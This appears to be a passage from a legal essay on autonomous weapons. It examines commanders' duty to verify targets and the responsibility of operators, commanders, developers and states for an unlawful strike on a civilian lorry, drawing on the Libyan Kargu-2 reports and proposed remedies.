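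The duty to verify a target is therefore a duty of conduct. A commander who did everything feasible does not breach it merely because the munition hit a lorry instead of a launcher, but one who made no effort to check breaches it even if the munition happens to hit a real launcher. The military considerations that affect what is feasible include the danger to soldiers who go to look at the target, competing demands for scarce reconnaissance aircraft, and the weapons available.

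The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. It also says that a technical feature, such as a self-deactivation timer, does not satisfy the duty by itself. Switching the munition off after two hours does not show that anyone checked for lorries. Sari similarly concludes that, other things being equal, people must take part if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

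On either view, choosing a munition without a link can breach the duty, depending on the alternatives. A commander who has both kinds and expects no jamming should normally use the one an operator can stop. If the enemy is jamming the whole square, a link may make no difference, so choosing a munition without one is not in itself a breach. The commander would still have to consider searching a smaller area, waiting for better information, or sending scouts to find the launcher and then using an ordinary missile.

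The hardest case is a commander who has only munitions without links because the defence ministry bought the cheaper model. The commander can't use equipment that the force doesn't have. But Kimberley Trapp, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, argues that the law requires states to develop the necessary information-gathering capabilities, in proportion to their resources. If she is right, the state might be in breach even though its commander did everything possible. Because her argument concerns gathering information, it supports a duty to buy a video link more clearly than a duty to buy an abort command.

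### Whether a machine may make part of the assessment

States in the UN expert group have long disagreed about whether legal judgements can be encoded in software. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite papers from the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia for the view that this is ultimately a technical question, and that the answer depends on the target and its surroundings. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement were among those who thought the rules require human judgement however good the technology becomes. Both sides expected users to foresee whether a weapon's effects would be unlawful.

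The ICRC would let machines perform technical tasks but wants people to determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical tasks from the legal judgment. Choosing whether to set the munition's threshold at 80% or 95%, for example, is a legal decision as well as an engineering one, because it determines how much doubt the attacker accepts before striking.

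Sari argues that if only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can assess the particular target before the weapon finds it, no autonomous weapon can comply with the law. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not, since its treaty proposals would permit some of these weapons. If the ICRC wants to permit them, in Sari's view, it has to let machines make part of the assessment.

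The ICRC's method may let a commander make the legal assessment before knowing which target the munition will strike. If the commander knows that nothing in the square except enemy launchers can trigger it, they have already judged whether each possible target is a military objective. This might work in an empty desert, but it fails if a lorry carrying pipes could enter the square and trigger the munition. The method therefore depends on the strict limits the ICRC wants on area, duration and surroundings.

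Sari argues that machines may help because Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide upon attacks but does not restrict the methods they use. He adds that the French text is not confined to natural persons, but this argument is weak because he acknowledges that the equally authentic English and Spanish texts are confined to them. He also doesn't need it, since he accepts that the duty remains with people even when they rely on machines.

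Another objection is that a machine arguably cannot doubt. When attackers are in doubt about an object that normally has a civilian use, such as a lorry, they must presume that it is civilian. Sari replies that software can follow this presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only if the confidence score measures the right kind of doubt. Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers, and the munition passes over four launchers during its search. The table shows the average number of matches for different amounts of traffic.

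| Lorries in the search area | Correct matches | False matches | Chance that a match is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 | 2 | 64% |
| 800 | 3.6 | 8 | 31% |

The software and its threshold are the same in both rows. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which would be true with 200 lorries but not with 800. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and even 64% would hardly satisfy that. Sari rejects any fixed figure and thinks the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. Under any of these standards, somebody has to know about the traffic, which the munition's score does not take into account. If a closed bridge diverts 600 lorries into the square at 15:00, an assessment that was adequate at 14:00 is no longer adequate.

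The UN group's June 2026 draft left open how much of the legal assessment machines may do. It called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which, as Sari observes, could mean either that a person must make the assessment or that a person must be accountable for it.

Sari would allow people to delegate all four elements when the military disadvantage of involving a person would exceed the civilian harm that involvement could prevent. The machine would also have to verify targets well enough, and the military benefit of relying on it would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm. A gun defending a ship at sea could meet these conditions, because waiting for a person might mean losing the ship. The loitering munition seldom could while its link works, because little is lost if it circles for ten seconds while an operator looks. So even on Sari's more permissive view,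 the commander should normally have a person check the object. If the link may fail, the commander has to judge before launch whether the munition could verify targets well enough alone in that afternoon's traffic. That judgment is close to the advance assessment that the ICRC requires.

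## Who answers for an unlawful strike after activation

Suppose the commander makes that judgement and launches the munition. It mistakes a civilian lorry loaded with steel pipes for a rocket launcher, destroys it and kills the driver. Who answers for the death depends partly on what the operator could have done, so it helps to compare three versions of the case:

- *No link.* The munition has no radio link, so nobody can watch it or stop it.
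- *Too little time.* The link works, but the munition hits the lorry 12 seconds after making its match, and the operator would need 12.5 seconds to stop it.
- *Ignored warning.* The munition circles for a minute before it dives. The picture clearly shows pipes, a police officer has just radioed that a builder's lorry is on the road, and the operator still doesn't send the abort command.

The driver's death doesn't by itself mean anyone broke the law, because the duty to verify is a duty of conduct. A commander who breached that duty by skipping a feasible check of the traffic still may not have committed a crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that war crimes law does not criminalise a failure to take precautions. A prosecutor has to prove an unlawful attack and a guilty state of mind.

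Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must kill or seriously injure somebody. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has no such condition and also covers attacks on civilian objects. If the driver had been away from the lorry, destroying it could still be a crime under the statute, but not under the protocol's rule on attacking civilians.

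### What the operator knew

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Article 85 of Additional Protocol I requires that the person acted "wilfully". According to the ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of harm without being certain that it will follow.

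The table applies both tests to an operator who could still stop the dive.

| Operator's state of mind | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | "Intentionally" (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is a civilian lorry and wants to destroy it | Met | Met |
| Is practically certain it is a civilian lorry and doesn't care | Met | Met |
| Thinks it may well be a civilian lorry and takes the chance | Met, on the usual reading | Probably not met, but disputed |
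| Carelessly forgets to look at the picture | Not met | Not met |
| Looks carefully and honestly sees a launcher | Not met | Not met |

Sources disagree about whether an operator who knowingly risks an unlawful strike has the required criminal intent. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 strictly and cites the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in which the court declined to treat accepting a risk as enough. Bo and colleagues consider the question more open, because the statute's definition of attacking civilians includes the word "intentionally". Some scholars think that word could cover *dolus eventualis*, a term used in much of Europe for foreseeing a harmful result and reconciling oneself to it. An operator who knows the target may be a lorry rather than a launcher, and is reconciled to hitting a lorry, has that state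 of mind. An operator who knows the same thing but hopes it's a launcher is reckless in the narrower sense.

The operator who ignored the warning might therefore be guilty under one treaty but not the other. If they believed the police officer, they were practically certain that the lorry was civilian, which satisfies both tests. If they suspected that the officer had confused two vehicles and took the risk, they probably satisfy only the protocol's test. A prosecutor would have to infer what the operator believed from what they saw, heard and said.

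Many operators who supervise badly would escape conviction even if the standard were lowered to recklessness. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of research by the lawyer Marta Bo, explains that even *dolus eventualis* would often be missing when people work with such systems, because autonomy changes the conditions in which they think and decide. An operator who believes the red box marked "launcher" because the last thirty were correct doesn't foresee that this one may be a lorry. Automation bias can therefore reduce the chance that the operator stops a strike that kills the lorry's driver, while also making the operator less likely to be guilty of a crime.

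### Whether doing nothing can be a crime

The operator who ignored the warning had no reason to expect the lorry when they launched the munition. Once they knew about it, they could have aborted the attack but did nothing. Criminal law normally requires the guilty act and the guilty mind to coincide, so a prosecutor would have to argue that failing to stop the attack was itself the crime.

It is difficult to hold an operator criminally responsible for failing to stop an unlawful strike because the treaties describe active conduct, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that most national legal systems nevertheless accept "commission by omission". The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of somebody who could easily save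 a drowning person and chooses not to. Someone who fails to act is liable only if they had a legal duty to act and the ability to do so.

The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack could satisfy the first condition. Bo thinks this duty applies to operators, though she concedes that a defence lawyer could argue that monitoring an attack isn't the same as carrying it out. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches (its most serious war crimes) that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute is less clear on omissions. Its drafters dropped a general rule on them because delegates couldn't agree on the requirements, and scholars still disagree about what the rule's absence means.

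The three versions of the lorry case differ in whether the operator could have prevented the driver's death. The operator without a link could do nothing. The operator with 12 seconds could not have aborted the strike in time, and only the operator who ignored the warning could have saved the driver. Bo concludes that the law can hold people responsible for failing to stop a weapon only if they are able to supervise and halt it, and she favours a treaty that requires this control.

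Her argument adds to the case for supervision. At present, a force that buys munitions without links shields its operators from this charge but also leaves them unable to save anyone. A duty to keep a link would end that legal advantage, though it would protect the driver only if the operator had enough time to use the link and did so.

### What the commander knew and ordered

A commander can commit a war crime directly by ordering the attack, and liability then depends mainly on what they knew at launch. In the earlier calculation with 800 lorries in the search area, 69% of the munition's matches were lorries. Suppose the commander knew this and still launched a munition without a link, with no military need urgent enough to justify it. That is reckless, so it could satisfy the protocol's "wilfully". But a 69% chance is well short of practical certainty, so it probably doesn't satisfy Article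 30.

If the commander launched five such munitions, and each attacked its first match independently of the others, the chance that at least one would hit a lorry would be 1 − 0.31⁵, or about 99.7%. The commander would then be practically certain of hitting a lorry, though not in any particular launch. Article 30's wording doesn't settle whether a court should consider the launches separately or together. The answer could matter a great deal when forces use large numbers of weapons with a known error rate.

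Such an attack also resembles an *indiscriminate* one, which strikes military and civilian objects without distinguishing between them. Neither treaty contains a separate war crime for indiscriminate attacks that violate the rule of distinction. International judges have instead treated them as attacks on civilians, for example in the cases of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda. Bo sees a difficulty with this, because attacking civilians suggests aiming at them, while an indiscriminate attacker usually only takes the risk of hitting them.

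A commander need not understand everything about the software. Bo and colleagues accept that users may rely on others' earlier work, including tests, legal reviews and weapons manuals. But if a commander uses the munition over roads with heavy lorry traffic, against the manual's instructions, a prosecutor could use this as evidence of what the commander knew or intended.

### Why a munition is not a subordinate

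Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control when the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for investigation. "Should have known" is a form of negligence, so Article 28 seems to offer a way to convict the careless commanders whom Article 30 does not cover.

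Some lawyers would therefore treat an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that commanders control such a weapon much as they control soldiers, by limiting its area, changing its task or withdrawing it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, so by this reasoning artillery would be a subordinate too. She also examines the signs of effective control that the International Criminal Court listed in its 2016 trial judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician later acquitted on appeal. They include the power to promote and discipline people, but a commander cannot promote or discipline a munition, or deter it by threatening punishment.

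Spadaro's other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that command responsibility requires someone else to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Software has no guilty mind, so the munition can't commit a war crime. The rule can apply only if a human subordinate, such as the operator, commits one. If the operator had no link to the munition or too little time to intervene, the operator committed no crime, so Article 28 doesn't apply however careless the commander was.

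Command responsibility might apply when the operator ignored a warning, for example if the commander had left the operator on duty after they ignored similar warnings twice that week, or if the commander learned of the strike and never reported it. But if the operator was merely reckless, and the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, the operator committed no crime under the statute. The commander would then not be liable under command responsibility, even though the standard for commanders is lower.

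### The developer

Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the software misidentifies loads of pipes, and the developer left this out of the manual. A prosecutor who charged the developer over the software's mistake would still have to overcome problems of timing, causation and intent.

War crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, for no particular war. A developer who updates the software during a war has a weaker defence on this point. Even then, one team may have labelled the training images, another may have written the matching software, and the unit's own specialists may have adjusted the profile. Bo and colleagues explain that the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused developer's contribution had a substantial effect on the crime.

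Intent is the biggest obstacle to convicting a developer of assisting a crime. The Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A developer who hid a flaw to win a contract wanted the money and probably hoped nobody would die. There must also be a crime to assist, and in two versions of the lorry case there may not be one.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta also raises the possibility that, if this duty bound the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, seriously neglecting it could be an offence in itself. A prosecutor could then concentrate on the hidden test results without having to trace their effect on one dive. Gaeta presents this only as a hypothesis that lawyers have yet to examine.

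### The state

State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and Gaeta argues that this includes what an autonomous weapon does when they use it, even if the user never intended it. Otherwise, she warns, it could become impossible to show that states had broken the law in combat. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Under the general rules on state responsibility, reparation can also mean restoring what was lost or formally acknowledging the wrong.

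The rules of state responsibility can cover a series of failures for which no criminal court could convict any one person. The defence ministry bought munitions without links, the legal reviewers didn't consider lorries, and the commander didn't ask about traffic. Each failure might breach one of the state's obligations even if none is a war crime. Bo and colleagues explain that a private developer's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But if the state failed to review the developer's product properly, that failure is itself a breach by the state.

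To be responsible for the strike, the state must also have broken a rule. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the munition still hit the lorry, the strike is attributable to the state but may not be unlawful. If it was not unlawful, the state owes no reparation for it.

The driver's family may also have nowhere to bring a claim. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons undermine victims' right to a remedy because it is unclear who the perpetrator is or how anyone made the decision to kill. In principle, the family can have a claim against the state without identifying the perpetrator. But states usually have immunity in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war, so the family may depend on its own government to pursue the matter.

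Iran, for example, took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. No sailor had to be convicted for the families to be compensated, but the settlement came nearly eight years after the loss and depended on a government willing to bring the case.

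### Whether this leaves a gap

The idea of a responsibility gap is older than most of this legal debate. Gaeta traces it to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who pointed out that machines which learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes their makers and users can't foresee. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. In his view, if a machine makes its own choices, it is unfair to hold its programmers or commanders responsible for them, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

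In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that commanders and operators would generally escape criminal liability unless they meant to misuse the weapon, and that immunity and problems of proof would defeat most civil claims against militaries and manufacturers.

Sparrow's argument doesn't fit the loitering munition well, because the weapon's software doesn't learn after delivery and testers can measure how often it confuses lorries with launchers. People can be responsible for accepting a known error rate. The argument would be much stronger for a weapon whose behaviour kept changing after its last test.

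Critics make several replies. Gaeta holds that the user always performs the material act of the attack, even when the weapon engages something the user never intended. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu writes that commanders are "always accountable" for the weapons they employ. Both are good answers to the claim that only the machine acted, but neither shows that the person who acted had a guilty mind. The careless commander in the lorry case could therefore agree with both and still escape conviction.

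In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, accepts that sometimes no one is to blame. He compares an unforeseeable software error to a fault that sends a satellite-guided bomb into a civilian building, which is a tragedy but probably not a violation. He thinks a commander can use this excuse only once, because after the first accident the commander must investigate or report it and try to prevent another. A commander who keeps using the weapon without doing so can no longer call the problem unforeseeable.

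The comparison with ordinary accidents is fair, but Miller's "once" may be too optimistic for software that can fail in many ways. After the error with the pipes, the munition might mistake a mobile crane for a launcher, and then a trailer of hay bales. Each error would be new, but after three of them a commander could hardly claim surprise that the software makes errors. Miller's argument also assumes that command responsibility covers a commander whose weapon makes such errors, and Spadaro's point about the missing underlying crime makes that doubtful.

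The table shows what remains in each version.

| Version | Operator | Commander | State | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | No crime, because unable to act | Possible crime if aware of a grave risk at launch; probably not if only careless | Responsible if somebody missed a feasible precaution | Carelessness can be unlawful without being anybody's crime |
| Too little time | No crime, because unable to act in time | The same, including the decision about how many munitions one person supervises | The same | The same, with a risk that the operator takes the blame |
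| Ignored warning | Probable crime if practically certain; if only reckless, mainly under the protocol | Possible crime if they knew or should have known about the operator | Responsible | None if the operator was practically certain and the court accepts omissions; otherwise possible under the Rome Statute |

Autonomy probably makes an old gap in accountability more common. A pilot who bombs the lorry normally has to look for a target first, and may notice the pipes. A commander who sends a munition into the square never sees the lorry, so there is less guilty knowledge for a prosecutor to prove. Bo and colleagues also warn that an autonomous weapon could help a user hide what they knew or intended.

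### Blame for an operator who had no time

People may blame someone for an unlawful strike even if no court could convict that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

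The operator with 12 seconds is in this position. The unit's records list them as the supervisor, the screen showed the pipes, and the abort command worked. A hurried inquiry could report that "the operator failed to abort" without asking whether an abort could have arrived in time. Under the Responsibility Quantification model, this operator's share in the outcome would be zero, since the software's output had already determined it. The requirement that a person be able to act should protect them from a criminal conviction, but their superiors could still end their career.

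Institutions don't always react this way. Central Command, for example, found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Elish's idea is also no defence for an operator who had a minute, a clear picture and a warning. The answer in each case depends on how much time and information the operator really had, and the developer and the commander mostly decided that.

Writing down everyone's role in advance would make it harder to push blame down the chain of command. A text that the UN group's chair circulated in April 2026 asked states to operate these weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. That phrase alone wouldn't help the operator. Bo and colleagues found in 2022 that states had endorsed the principle but that it was still unclear what such a chain looks like for an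 autonomous weapon.

### What outsiders could establish in Libya

All of this assumes that somebody can find out what the operator saw and did. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes near its target, shows how hard that may be. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-backed Libyan government attacked convoys and retreating troops loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel's account, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, names the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons involved and describes these weapons as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

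The Lieber Institute article notes that the panel didn't say for certain that an unsupervised drone had killed anyone, or say whether anybody had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* adds that the claim about autonomous attacks rested on one confidential source. News reports soon went further than the panel, suggesting that a machine had hunted people by itself for the first time.

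The Turkish side denied it. According to The EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir acknowledges that autonomous attack is technically possible but insists that people control the drone's flight to the target. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, though they could still be right.

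Witnesses could hardly have settled the matter. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that an autonomous drone looks just like one that a person controls, and that even taking the drone apart may not reveal what it can do. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets in the same offensive, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

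Suppose a Kargu-2 had destroyed a civilian lorry in that fighting. Investigators could not tell from the wreck whether the UN panel's source or the manufacturer was right about how the weapon was used. If the source was right, the strike would resemble the version without a link, and a prosecutor would look at whoever programmed the mission and ordered the launch. If the manufacturer was right, a person chose to attack and could have cancelled the strike, so the operator would have much more to explain.

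Scholars have no court ruling on the Libyan reports, or on any similar strike, to guide them. Bo, Spadaro and Gaeta argue from judgments about human fighters, such as those in Katanga and Bemba, so any conclusion about the lorry case is a prediction of how judges would rule.

### Proposed remedies

If recklessness were clearly sufficient for a war crime, both the operator who knowingly took the risk and the commander who knew that most matches would be lorries could be held criminally responsible. States can adopt this standard in their own criminal law without waiting for the Rome Statute to change. Bo and colleagues note that some states already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others might treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary matter.

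A recklessness standard still leaves out the commander who never thought about traffic. A negligence standard would cover that commander, but it could also worsen the problem Elish describes, because a tired operator with 12 seconds to act is easy to accuse of carelessness. An offence of negligent supervision should therefore require proof that the operator had enough time and a usable picture. It should also cover the person who assigned three munitions to one screen.

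In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons can cause disasters that look like war crimes although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes holding the state accountable for serious violations of this kind, much as tort law makes people and companies pay for injuries that aren't crimes. If this liability were strict, so that fault didn't matter, the driver's family would only have to show that the state's munition destroyed a civilian lorry.

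Automatic compensation would help the victim's family most when the operator had no link to the weapon or too little time to intervene, which is where criminal law offers least. But nobody would be condemned for the death, and a rich military might treat the payments as a running cost. If only victims of autonomous weapons received automatic compensation, a commander would also have a financial reason to use artillery instead, even if it killed more civilians. States would have to accept the scheme, and there is little sign that the main military powers would.

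Better records would help with every other remedy. Bo and colleagues think digital logs might make it easier to trace an attack back to particular people, though opaque software could make it harder to explain. For the munition, a useful log would record the following:

- the software version and target profile, and who approved them;
- the commander's limits and assumptions, which an advance control directive would already contain;
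- when the munition made its match, how strong the match was, and when the alert reached the operator;
- what the picture showed, whether the link was working, and every command the operator sent.

A log showing an alert at 15:30:01 and an impact at 15:30:12 would help to clear the operator, while one showing a minute of sharp pictures after the police officer's message would count against the operator. The version without a link is the hardest to document, because the munition can't transmit its log and may destroy it on impact. A recorder that survived the explosion would preserve the log, but it would add weight and expense, and the enemy might recover it first.

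States already have to investigate suspected war crimes, but they follow no common standard and rarely publish much about how they do it. Miller proposes that a senior headquarters with technical experts investigate a weapon's unexpected attacks. He adds that if investigators can't find out why the software acted as it did, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This demanding rule would give militaries a strong reason to buy software that experts can explain.

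Even with an internal investigation, outsiders would still depend on the state that fired the weapon for evidence, as they did in Libya. A duty to keep logs would help the driver's family much more if the state also had to store them where the unit couldn't alter them and show them to an independent investigator.
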